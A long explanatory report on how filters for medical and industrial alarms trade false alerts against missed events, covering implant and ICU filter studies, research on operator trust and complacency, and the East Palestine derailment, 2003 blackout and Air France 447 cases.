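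Filters seem to remove fewer false alerts in clinics than in their makers' tests. Medtronic says its AccuRhythm filter removes 89.5% of false atrial fibrillation alerts and 78.4% of false pause alerts from its older implant. *Optimising implantable loop recorder alerts with artificial intelligence* (Arabia, Calvi and colleagues, 2025) reports reductions of 33% and 62%, respectively, among 800 patients with that implant or its successor. All the remaining false alerts came from patients whose implants picked up a weak signal, so a better-placed implant might have helped them more than a better filter. A press release from the monitoring company PaceMate, *New Study in Heart Rhythm Highlights Significant Reductions in Alert Burden*, reports 20% fewer alerts at 26 American centres.

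*Accuracy of implantable loop recorders* (Kamsani, Middeldorp and colleagues, 2026) compared devices from four manufacturers. Physicians checked all 25,826 alerts from 1,140 patients. They found that 73% of alerts were real for Boston Scientific, 56% for Medtronic with AccuRhythm, 51% for Abbott and 23% for a Biotronik implant older than the one sold with SmartECG. The comparison isn't tied to one manufacturer's product, but at least two of its authors have declared in other papers that they consulted for device makers.

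Boston Scientific's implants did best here but produced the most unneeded alerts per patient in the American study. One possible reason is that Katapadi and colleagues also counted real but repeated alerts about known arrhythmias as unneeded, and a filter that removes only false alerts wouldn't reduce those.

### Adding a second filter

Implicity, a French company, sells a filter that works on implants from all four manufacturers, including implants that already have a filter. Crespin and colleagues, five of whom worked for Implicity, tested an earlier version on Medtronic implants without a filter. Varma, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), at least one of whom works for Implicity, tested the new version on 2,659 episodes in *Performance of a cloud-based AI solution for reducing false positive alerts*. Birgersdotter-Green, Ojeda and colleagues (2025), five of whom are Abbott employees, tested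 Abbott's filter on atrial fibrillation in *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*.

| Filter | False episodes removed | Real episodes lost |
|---|---|---|
| Implicity, earlier version (Crespin and colleagues) | 76.0% | 7 of 516 (1.4%) |
| Implicity, new version, on implants without a filter (Varma and colleagues) | 75.6% | 5.7% |
| Implicity, new version, on implants with a filter (Varma and colleagues) | 61.6% | 1.7% |
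| Abbott (Birgersdotter-Green and colleagues) | 72.6% | 0 of 1,004 |

The seven episodes that Implicity's earlier version lost were all ambiguous, and one of the experts had judged each of them normal at first. Abbott's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the 1,004 detections came from at most 39 patients. A filter that works on one patient's signal will probably classify most of that patient's episodes correctly.

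The results for the new Implicity filter leave out the 22% of episodes that experts couldn't interpret or were unsure about. These unclear episodes were more common in implants that already had a filter. According to DAIC's *New Study Uncovers Why False Positives Persist in AI-Equipped Implantable Cardiac Monitors* (2026), 32.9% of the episodes from those implants needed no action and 30.6% were indeterminate. Implicity (2026) counted 483 episodes in this group, so the new filter removed about 98 of 159 false episodes and lost three of 176 real ones. The other 148 were indeterminate, so nobody knows how many of them the filter should have kept.

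A second filter can't recover real episodes that the first one removed, and this study didn't count those losses. If the first filter keeps 98.2% of real episodes and the second keeps 98.3% of those, 96.5% reach the clinic.

The US medical regulator, the FDA (2026), cleared the new version in July. Implicity's target was for the filter to keep at least 92% of real episodes, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. For implants without their own filter, that lower end was 92.4%, just above the target. On Medtronic implants of this kind, the new version kept 93.1% of real episodes, compared with 98.6% for the earlier version in its own test. The two tests may have used different episodes or standards, but these results don't show that the new version loses fewer events.

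### Intensive-care alarms since 2015

Filters for bedside monitors in intensive care face the same trade-off, but have seconds to decide instead of hours. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that 72% to 99% of alarms from these monitors are false or need no response. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* cites a study in which 88.8% of arrhythmia alarms were false.

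It also describes an early method that checked heart alarms against the patient's blood pressure. The method suppressed 59.7% of false alarms. It lost 9.4% of the real alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, but no other real alarms.

In 2015 PhysioNet, an open archive of medical recordings, held a competition to improve the filtering of false alarms. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* (Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2016) reports that algorithms suppressed 88% of false alarms but also 8% of true ones. With 30 more seconds of data, they suppressed 80% of false alarms and only 1% of true ones.

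Suppose a ward has 1,000 arrhythmia alarms, of which 888 are false. The faster method would leave staff with 210 alarms and lose nine real ones. Waiting 30 seconds would leave 289 alarms and lose one real one. Handling 79 more alarms to catch eight more real events seems reasonable, but 30 seconds is a long delay for a patient whose heart has stopped.

Much recent work uses VTaC, a newer collection of about 5,000 ventricular tachycardia alarms. On this collection, the Syed and Yasaei method described earlier silenced 1.5% of the genuine alarms and 74.8% of the false ones. That is close to the slower result from 2015, on a type of alarm that was especially hard for the early method. Because VTaC contains only this type, the scores don't show how much the field has improved overall.

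Some papers emphasise the false alarms that filtering removes and say little about the real events it loses. *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* reports that its network correctly dismissed 85.6% of false alarms in VTaC. The network's overall accuracy of 83.2% implies that it also dismissed nearly a quarter of genuine alarms, which would be dangerous on a ward. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* criticises two hospital studies that cut alarms per patient without reporting how this affected detection of real events.

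*Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (2026) notes that loose sensors and moving patients can produce signals that closely resemble a real arrhythmia. Existing methods still struggle with severe noise and with kinds of interference that weren't in their training data.

### Events that never reach the filter

A study that starts with flagged episodes can't count the events the sensor missed. Crespin and colleagues, for example, had only episodes that the implants had already classified as abnormal. A filter could keep every real event it receives even if the implant had missed half of all real events.

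Finding those events requires a second, continuous recording. Birgersdotter-Green and colleagues had 135 patients with implanted monitors also wear an external heart recorder for up to a week, and a laboratory marked every episode of atrial fibrillation without seeing the implants' results. The implants detected 99.4% of the 522 episodes that lasted at least two minutes. An older Abbott model had detected 94.5% in a similar study. If a filter kept 98% of the episodes the older model detected, about 93% of all episodes would reach the clinic.

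The new result is reassuring for atrial fibrillation, but it doesn't cover shorter episodes or other arrhythmias. A week is also too short to test a sensor on the rare heart pauses that make some people faint once a year.

Implants also lose events they have detected. Biotronik's newer model sends at most five arrhythmia recordings a day. The Japanese Heart Rhythm Society's *Expert Consensus Statement* warns that new recordings can overwrite important older ones because the memory is small, although automatic transmission reduces this risk. In the Scottish study, 104 of the 445 patients lost their connection to the monitoring service at some point. A count of what the filter suppressed wouldn't include any delayed or lost recordings from these patients.

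### Why the percentage lost doesn't measure harm

The percentage of real events lost depends on what researchers count. Abbott's implant missed 0.6% of atrial fibrillation episodes and 7% of the total time patients spent in atrial fibrillation, but it detected the condition in all 39 patients who had it. Detection per patient matters most when a doctor is deciding whether someone has atrial fibrillation, while a doctor checking whether treatment has reduced it would care more about the missed time.

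Counting episodes also gives a few patients a lot of weight. Van Krimpen, John and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification*, tested a filter on 4,271 pacemaker episodes, 3,125 of them from six patients. The filter left uncertain cases to people and made two errors in the 92% of episodes it classified confidently. Neither error hid a real arrhythmia. The approach is promising, but most of the episodes were real, so the test is better evidence that the filter can recognise arrhythmias in a few patients than that it can safely discard false alerts from many.

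The harm from losing an event also depends on whether the event happens again and whether knowing about it would change the treatment. Losing one of 50 similar recordings may do no harm. It still counts as one lost event, just like losing the only recording of a long pause in the heartbeat, which could leave a patient's fainting unexplained.

Even perfect detection may not improve health much. *The effect of arrhythmia monitoring in post-MI patients* (2026) reports a trial of implanted monitors in high-risk patients after a heart attack. The rate of cardiovascular death or hospital admission was 16% lower with monitoring, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 10% higher. The trial ended early, so it doesn't rule out a benefit. It's still unclear how much monitoring helps these patients, so it's even less clear how much harm losing 2.6% of recordings would do.

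People also miss events when they review unfiltered data. In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, 14,606 patients wore external monitors for an average of about two weeks. Technicians completely missed a critical arrhythmia in 44 of every 1,000 patients, while an AI model did so in about three. Reviewers of implant data probably miss fewer, because judging a short recording that an implant has already flagged is easier than searching two weeks of signal. Still, a filter that loses 2% of events could improve care overall if reviewers then missed fewer of the rest.

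### What carries over to factories

The loss rates for heart recordings are a poor guide to those for factory alarms because confirmed faults are much rarer than confirmed arrhythmias. Physicians found 708 real arrhythmias in 2,000 recordings. In the factory with 10,000 vibration sensors, only one unfiltered alarm in about 15,000 was real, so a random sample of 2,000 alarms would probably contain no real faults. Engineers would have to check more than ten million alarms over about two years to find 708 real faults.

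Alarms are also harder to check in a factory. A physician can usually judge an arrhythmia from the recording alone, but an engineer who has only a 20-byte summary may need to open the machine. A factory also couldn't match the more than one million heart recordings that Medtronic used to train AccuRhythm.

Factories also need much stricter filters. Rejecting 43% of alarms, as SmartECG did with recordings, would leave the factory with about 8,200 a day. Getting down to six an hour would mean rejecting 99%. None of the heart-monitor studies tested a filter that strict, and tightening one of their filters that far would probably lose far more than 2% of real events.

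The findings about workload are more useful because industrial sensors can also have loose mountings and weak signals. Engineers should therefore check whether a few nodes produce most of the alarms before they buy a better filter. They should also count the alarms the filter suppresses, as the Scottish hospitals did, because a fall in total alarms can have other causes.

A filter that rejects a few per cent of real alarms may lose a much smaller share of lasting faults. Unlike a brief arrhythmia, a cracked bearing can keep raising alarms until someone repairs it.

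## How do people respond when they see only filtered alerts?

An operator can trust an alarm system in two ways. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming all is well when none does. False alarms mainly damage compliance, because each one shows the operator that an alarm may mean nothing. Misses mainly damage reliance, because an operator who finds a fault that set off no alarm starts checking the readings during quiet periods. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) point out in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* that too much compliance or reliance is also harmful. An operator may stop a healthy pump because of a false alarm, or let a failing one run because nothing sounded.

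Operators learn about false alarms much faster than they learn about missed faults. In the factory with 10,000 vibration sensors, unfiltered false alarms would arrive ten times a minute. If there is one fault a day and the sensors miss one in 20, they miss a fault about every three weeks, and the operator hears of it only if someone traces the breakdown back to the sensor. Operators therefore learn a lot from experience about whether to trust an alarm, but almost nothing about whether the absence of an alarm means there is no fault.

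### The cry wolf effect

The cry wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or ignore them, after many false ones. Alarm fatigue is a broader term, common in hospitals, for what happens to staff who hear alarms all day, most of them false or needing no response.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, measured both kinds of trust at once. Thirty-two students kept a drifting target on course with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of 80 short trials, the gauge left its safe range and they had to press a key. Three of the four groups had an aid that alerted them when it detected a failure, and they knew in advance what kind of mistakes it made.

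| Aid | Failures announced (of 40) | False alarms | Time to respond to an announced failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s (same failures, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid gave false alarms took nearly twice as long to respond as students with no aid. They still reported 93% of the real failures, apparently after checking the gauge themselves. Students whose aid often missed failures still responded to its rare alarms at once, but they relied on it less. They kept looking at the gauge and caught 95% of the failures the aid missed.

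False alarms also reduced reliance, which is harder to explain. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But they steered badly even then, with an average error of 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone group and no more than 131 for the other two. With eight or fewer people per group, the gap between 243 and 182 could be chance. One possible reason for the poor steering is that 72 alarms in 80 trials are distracting. Another is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and conclude that the whole system is poor.

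In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) tried to make false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red light meant that a detection aid had found a 3, and a green light meant that it hadn't. The students learned after every answer whether they were right. Green lights were correct 90% of the time throughout this comparison. The students relied on them when 95% of red lights were correct, but not at all when only 75% were. Making the green lights less accurate had no such effect on how the students responded to red ones.

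The students would have done better if they had always followed the lights. The better aids were right about 92% of the time, while the students' scores in the last round correspond to an accuracy of at most 88%. People who double-check a good filter can make the results worse, at least when they see the same information as the filter and judge it less well.

*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) found a stronger cry wolf effect than earlier work had led researchers to expect. Drivers watched short dashcam videos and pressed a key when they saw a hazard. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and beeps accompanied 80% of them. When the beep came half a second early, drivers responded about 0.4 seconds sooner than they did without one.

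In the second experiment only half the videos contained a hazard, so some beeps were false alarms. For one group of drivers 80% of the beeps were correct, and for the other 50%. Drivers in both groups, 48 in total, ignored the beeps and detected hazards no faster or more accurately than without them. Earlier simulator studies had found that warnings could speed up braking even when more than 20% were false. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a rule of thumb that an aid is worse than no aid somewhere below 70% to 75% reliability, so an aid at 80% should have been worth using.

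Song and Wolfe suggest that people react to the number of false alarms as well as the percentage. Their drivers heard at least 20 in a session, whereas those in several of the earlier studies heard eight or fewer. If so, a percentage of false alarms that seems acceptable in a small test may be intolerable in a large network. But the drivers were alert, had nothing else to do and already found over 90% of the hazards, so the beeps could not help them much, though they might have helped a tired driver who was talking to a passenger.

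### Complacency, rare events and lost practice

A filter that is nearly always right creates the opposite problem, complacency. People monitor an automated system less closely than its real error rate warrants, so they miss its failures or respond to them late. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) produced the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance, but they also found that people whose only task was to monitor the system detected its failures very well, however reliable it was.

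*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews research in which complacency was worst when people juggled several tasks and the automation was highly and constantly reliable. Eye-tracking showed that people who missed the automation's errors had looked at it less. Moving the automated task to the middle of the screen didn't solve the problem, so the cause is probably where people direct their attention rather than where the display sits.

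Looking away from a reliable system is often sensible, because an operator who watched 10,000 healthy motors would neglect everything else. Looking away becomes complacency when people overestimate the system's reliability, which is easy to do if it rarely fails. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

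An explicit all-clear can make people miss visible problems. In four experiments described in *The message matters* (2024), people searched breast X-rays for cancer with advice from a computer. They missed more cancers when the message was "No Recall" than when it was "Recall", although they could see the X-ray in both cases.

People also miss events just because they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

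The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 images in one session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The radiologists knew that the second session was an experiment, so rarity wasn't the only difference, but they would probably be more careful with real patients.

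In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People remain about as good at telling a target from a harmless object, but they want more evidence before they report a target. This shift was large, although smaller studies reported bigger effects, which may mean that some weak results were not published.

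Skill loss is the least certain of these dangers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of it. That study compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, either before or after their clinics introduced an AI detector. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the drop, since the study covered only two three-month periods.

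Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report the reverse for beginners. In their study of only six doctors, those who trained with an AI detector did better in their later colonoscopies. AI may help people who are still learning what to look for and make experienced people less attentive, but two small studies are not enough to establish this. In both studies, the AI marked suspicious spots while the doctor still saw the whole image. A sensor filter hides nearly all of the data from its operators, so they get much less practice.

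### Do fewer alarms mean better oversight?

The case for removing alarms is strong when they are false. In the experiments above, people with accurate alarms responded faster and trusted silence more. Filtering also makes real events a larger share of the alarms people see. In the factory, requiring both sensors of an independent pair to agree raises the share of real alarms from about one in 15,000 to one in nine. Research on rare targets suggests that an operator should then be much more willing to believe a real alarm.

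Raising the threshold can also reduce the number of alarms, but it removes real events along with false ones. An underwater mine-detection study shows that this can achieve little. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained one. An aid drew a box around suspected mines. At one setting, it flagged 24% of the mine-free images and missed 10% of the mines, while at the other it flagged 12% and missed 22%.

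The aid's stricter setting cut flags per 100 images from 57 to 45, but people were right 81% of the time with it and 82% with the looser setting. In their second round without any aid, they were right 84% of the time. Halving the false alarm rate therefore did not improve accuracy, and the aid did not help people who had practised the task.

In the gauge experiment, students did better overall with an aid that missed events than with one that raised false alarms, even though the first aid missed 32 of 40 failures. They did better because they could see the gauge and knew they had to watch it. The result doesn't apply to operators who receive only alarms, because they can't catch what the filter misses.

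Storing the raw readings doesn't help much if the operator has to search them unaided. Under the pair rule, the factory's filter would miss one fault about every ten days, or one per 72 million decisions by the pairs. Someone checking a random sample would almost never find one of these faults, which would be far rarer than the cancers that radiologists missed.

Whether fewer alarms improve oversight depends mainly on which alarms are removed and whether people have another practical way to find missed events. It also depends on how operators use the time they save. Complacency is worst among people with several tasks, so a company that gives operators extra duties because there are fewer alarms may lose part of the benefit.

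### What helps

When Knocton and colleagues told one group before each round how often the aid would give false alarms, the group became more consistent in reporting mines but not more accurate. It trusted the aid more than the uninformed group did, and was about equally ready to report a mine at both settings. The uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid flagged more images. Neither group was better at telling mines from other objects. The extra trust didn't depend on an accurate figure, because the researchers told participants that 24% or 12% of all trials would have a false alarm, when these were the shares of mine-free images.

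Because faults in a sensor network are so rare, operators would learn more from the share of alarms that turn out to be real than from the false alarm rate. An estimate of how many real events the filter misses would also be useful.

Feedback on decisions has mixed effects. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort good products from faulty ones in a task where half the products were faulty. Some students had an aid more accurate than they were, with 90% of its signals correct, and others had a worse one, with 70% correct. When students were told after each decision whether they were right, those with the good aid used it more and their results improved, but the others still followed the poor aid. Where targets were rare, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision was associated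 with an even greater reluctance to report them, probably because people were repeatedly told they were right to report nothing.

Some evidence supports showing people how confident the filter is. Song and Wolfe cite a driving-simulator study in which warnings graded by urgency led to fewer inappropriate reactions than all-or-nothing warnings, and drivers trusted them more. Softer wording may not be enough, though. In *The message matters*, describing a cancer as "likely" rather than "present" made no clear difference to the number of missed cancers. Giving a reason for an alarm may also help, since drivers forgive an unnecessary warning more readily if they can see what set it off. A trend line could show that a bearing is slowly getting worse before any alarm sounds, but none of these experiments tested one.

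An operator's confidence is a less reliable guide to their accuracy late in a shift. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 military personnel searched sonar scans at several points during more than 24 hours awake. With an automatic cuing aid, they detected threats about as well when exhausted as when less tired. But their confidence became a poorer indication of whether they were right, and they trusted the aid less although its behaviour hadn't changed. They never worked without the aid while exhausted, so the study doesn't show that the aid kept their performance up.

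The most direct way to reduce missed rare events is to add known test cases. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. About half also got 50 extra displays scattered through the task, all containing a T. The others got one block of 50 extra displays, half of which contained a T. Both groups received feedback on the extra displays, and both missed fewer of the real targets than they did without them, with hardly any false alarms. Across the two groups, the average time students searched before giving up also rose from 2.76 to 2.99 seconds. In another experiment with two kinds of target, the extra displays mainly helped people find the kind that appeared in them more often. Fake alarms about cracked bearings would therefore probably not help an operator notice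 a leaking valve.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that breast screening with inserted test images did not detect more cancers than screening in which two people read each image. Test alarms would also take up operators' time, and an operator who expects tests may be slower to send a technician to a real fault.

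Most of this evidence comes from short laboratory tasks done by volunteers, many of them students. None supervised a sensor network for months. Targets in these experiments were also far more common than real events are in a factory. Even in the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues combined, targets mostly appeared in 2% to 5% of cases. Airports come closest to using test cases in everyday work, since many countries require software that projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Becker and colleagues note that its main purpose so far has been to train screeners and monitor their performance, and that a direct benefit for finding real weapons is still only possible.

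## How have filters kept needed information from people?

On 3 February 2023, a freight train carrying vinyl chloride and other chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, because a wheel bearing had overheated. A trackside sensor had recorded a sudden rise in the bearing's temperature 41 minutes earlier and sent the reading to a desk, where nobody noticed it. Under the railroad's rules, the train would have kept going even if someone had noticed the reading.

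East Palestine and the other accidents described first in this section involved fixed, human-written rules rather than learned models. Investigators could read those rules and work out exactly why the information didn't get through, which is much harder with a neural network.

### The detectors and the desk at East Palestine

Norfolk Southern's train 32N had 149 freight cars, including 20 tank cars of hazardous materials. About every 10 to 20 miles, it passed a hot bearing detector, a trackside device with infrared sensors that measure the temperature of the bearings at both ends of each axle. According to the Federal Railroad Administration, the US railway safety regulator, a healthy bearing is typically 20 to 25°F warmer than the air. When a bearing is failing, the parts inside rub together, and the heat breaks down the grease until the bearing seizes. The end of the axle can then burn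 off and leave the car without support.

Norfolk Southern's system had two levels of alert. If a bearing was more than 200°F above the air temperature, the detector warned the crew by radio and also alerted a remote desk. Lesser alerts went only to the desk, and covered bearings between 170 and 200°F above the air temperature, bearings 115°F hotter than the one at the other end of the axle, and bearings that were heating up from one detector to the next.

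One analyst staffed the desk, working a 12-hour shift from home and monitoring alerts from the railroad's whole network. *Norfolk Southern botched call to blow open vinyl chloride tanks* (Funk, Krisher and Orsagos, 2024) reports that the analyst had no formal lunch or bathroom breaks.

| Time | Place | Bearing temperature above the air | Who received an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:45–7:13 pm | Eight detectors | 21–44°F | Nobody |
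| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38°F | Nobody |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | 103°F | The desk |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 253°F | The crew and the desk |

When the Salem alert arrived, the analyst was dealing with critical alerts on three other trains and didn't see it. A security camera near the track filmed fire and sparks coming from the bearing as the train passed. At 8:46, another camera in New Waterford filmed the bearing glowing. Norfolk Southern didn't own the cameras and couldn't see their footage.

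The engineer was already braking for a red signal when the last detector's alarm came over the radio. About a minute later, 38 cars derailed. Three tank cars broke open, and a fire damaged another 12 cars. About 2,100 residents had to stay away from home for five days. Three days after the derailment, officials burned the vinyl chloride from five tank cars because they feared an explosion. Federal investigators later judged the burn unnecessary.

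The anomaly was easy to detect. The bearing's first nine readings averaged 36°F with a standard deviation of about 9°F, so the Salem reading was more than seven standard deviations above normal. Norfolk Southern's software flagged it as a "temperature spike". But under the procedure for a spike, the analyst only had to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations centre, with no deadline. The train had to stop for an inspection only if several detectors had shown the bearing running hot.

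The railroad had reason to be cautious about acting on single readings. A train of 149 four-axle cars has nearly 1,200 bearings, so the 11 detectors took about 13,000 readings of this train. If one healthy reading in 10,000 looked like a spike, a rule of stopping for every spike would halt the train about once on this stretch alone. Whether that rule would have been practical depends on how often healthy bearings actually produce such readings. A phone call to the crew would have cost the railroad much less than a stop.

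### What the two investigations blamed

The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents, stressed in its June 2024 findings that the Salem detector had understated how bad the bearing's condition was. Part of the explanation is that heat from a burning bearing can take a while to reach the outside, where a detector can measure it (Fortune, 2024). The board also noted that no federal standards covered the detectors or how railroads should respond to them, and it recommended creating standards for both.

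The Federal Railroad Administration published its own report a month later. It had tested the detectors at Sebring, Salem and East Palestine with the railroad and the manufacturer, and concluded that the detectors worked as designed and did not contribute to the accident. It named the desk's procedures and staffing as possible contributing factors. If the rules had required the crew to stop and inspect the train after the Salem alert, they might have found the failing bearing in time.

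These findings are compatible. The detector measured the outside of the bearing correctly, but that measurement was a poor indicator of conditions inside. The agencies mainly differ over what to fix. The safety board's finding supports better sensors and more research, while the regulator's supports new procedures and more staff.

The case for changing the procedures looks stronger, because even the understated reading was abnormal enough to justify a closer look, and there were 41 minutes left to take one. A second analyst alone might not have been enough, because both agencies found that the rules didn't require a stop. The outcome would have depended on whether the analyst called the crew and whether the crew decided to stop.

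On 15 February the safety board asked for the locomotive's video from the last four detectors. By then Norfolk Southern had put the locomotives back into service, and new recordings had replaced the old ones before anyone could examine them.

### A correct alarm dismissed as "junk"

Three months later, another Norfolk Southern train derailed in New Castle, Pennsylvania. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1847* (2024) describes how a critical alert failed to reach both the desk and the crew. A detector measured a bearing at 253°F above the air temperature, by coincidence the same figure as at East Palestine. The bearing didn't fail until about 35 minutes later, so there was plenty of time to stop the train.

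Two days earlier, maintenance workers had removed the detector for track work and put it back with its wheel sensors swapped, so it registered the northbound train as southbound. Software in the railroad's back office found that this didn't match the direction on file and dismissed the alert as "junk", so the analyst never received it.

The detector also broadcast the alarm directly to the crew, but a loose antenna connection on the locomotive kept them from hearing it. Instead, they heard a "No Defects" message from another detector half a mile away, on a different line. They assumed the message was about their train and kept going, and nine cars derailed.

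Checking the direction of travel was reasonable, because a mismatch could mean the software had assigned the reading to the wrong train. But the temperature was correct, and the software discarded it because of an error in a different measurement. It could have forwarded the alert with a note about the mismatch. The false all-clear made things worse, because a crew that had heard nothing might have asked why.

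### What has changed since

After East Palestine, the largest US railroads promised to install about 1,000 new detectors and to stop a train whenever a bearing was more than 170°F above the air temperature, according to the Association of American Railroads' *Freight Railroads Announce Key Safety Measures in Drive to Zero Accidents*. Fortune reports that the detectors are meant to be 15 miles apart on average. By June 2024, Norfolk Southern had two people on the desk at a time and was trying for three.

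Fortune concludes that neither the new threshold nor the new spacing would have changed the outcome at East Palestine. It is clearly right about the threshold, since the Salem reading was only 103°F. The spacing is harder to judge. An average of 15 miles still allows the 19-mile gap between Salem and East Palestine, but a detector 15 miles past Salem would have been almost where the New Waterford camera filmed the bearing glowing, eight minutes before the derailment. An alarm there might have given the crew time to stop.

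A derailment in Kentucky in November 2023 also suggests that the spacing of detectors matters. According to Railway Age's *CSX*, the bearing was still below the 170°F threshold at the last detector the train passed. The train derailed about 21 miles later, two miles before the next detector.

The most relevant change is a shared rule for spotting bearings that are heating up. *FRA encourages railroads to make better use of hot bearing detector data* (Stephens, 2024) reports that the industry adopted the rule in November 2023 after comparing 150 algorithms that railroads were already using. The six largest railroads all now use it and share its alerts, according to the Association of American Railroads' *Freight Rail Safety Actions Since East Palestine* (2026). How much this helps depends on what happens after an alert, because Norfolk Southern's software had already caught the temperature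 rise at Salem.

The railroads also lowered the bearing temperature at which a car has to come out of service from 200 to 170°F, provided the bearing is hotter than others. Stephens dates the lower threshold to July 2023, and the Association dates its revised rule to July 2025. The Association says that comparing bearings avoids too many false alarms, because healthy ones can get very hot on sunny days. It also describes new inspection portals that take thousands of pictures of each passing car, from which AI software picks out possible defects for experts to review. Railroads are therefore now adding learned filters to the fixed ones.

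The government has mostly responded with advice. In July 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) urged railroads to analyse trends and to set and follow proper procedures for responding to detector data. Stephens notes that the agency also asked them to assign enough staff.

A bill in Congress would go further. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026) explains that no federal rule requires railroads to have these detectors. The bill would require one every 15 miles on average, compared with 25 under current voluntary practice, and would let the Department of Transportation decide when a detector's warning must stop a train. Rules on when trains must stop would address the gap at East Palestine more directly than closer spacing would, since the train passed plenty of detectors there.

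A House committee approved the measure in May 2026 as part of a larger transport bill. The railroads objected that the package contains costly mandates with no proven safety benefit, and said that 2025 was the industry's safest year by several measures (FreightWaves, *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*). In early November, Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had never voted on the bill and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress in January.

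### The 2003 blackout: an alarm system that stopped unnoticed

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. In its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force traced the blackout's start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran part of the grid from a control room in Akron.

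FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working at 2:14 pm. It had stalled while processing one alarm, and new alarms piled up behind it. The operators' screens still showed measurements, but nothing sounded or flashed when a measurement went out of range. The operators received no message that the alarms had failed.

Between 3:05 and 3:42, three major power lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut down. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. The operators would normally have received an alarm for each failure. Neighbouring grid operators phoned to ask about problems, but FirstEnergy staff tended to discount the calls because their own system showed nothing wrong.

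The company's computer support staff did know about a problem, because the system automatically paged them when the servers running the software failed. They got a server running again but didn't check with the operators whether the alarms worked. The alarms didn't work, and the operators realised this only at about 3:42. At 4:06 another major line shut down, and the failures then spread too fast for anyone to stop.

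The operators needed to know that the alarm software had stopped working. Better detection wouldn't have helped, because the measurements were there and the limits were set correctly. A regular test alarm could have revealed the failure within minutes, but a heartbeat from the server might not have, since the restarted server was running without working alarms.

### Air France 447: a warning that stopped when the readings became extreme

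Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off. The pilot flying the plane pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift.

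The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the plane was still stalled and falling. The warning depends on the angle at which air meets the wings, which small vanes on the fuselage measure. The vanes need a strong airflow to measure this angle reliably, so the software treated their readings as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. An airliner normally moves that slowly only on the runway. But this one was falling with its nose so high that its measured airspeed dropped below the limit, and the software rejected the readings that showed how badly it had stalled.

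The rule also made the warning misleading. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, but it could stop when he pulled back. A pilot trying to stop the warning would have learned to pull back when he needed to lower the nose.

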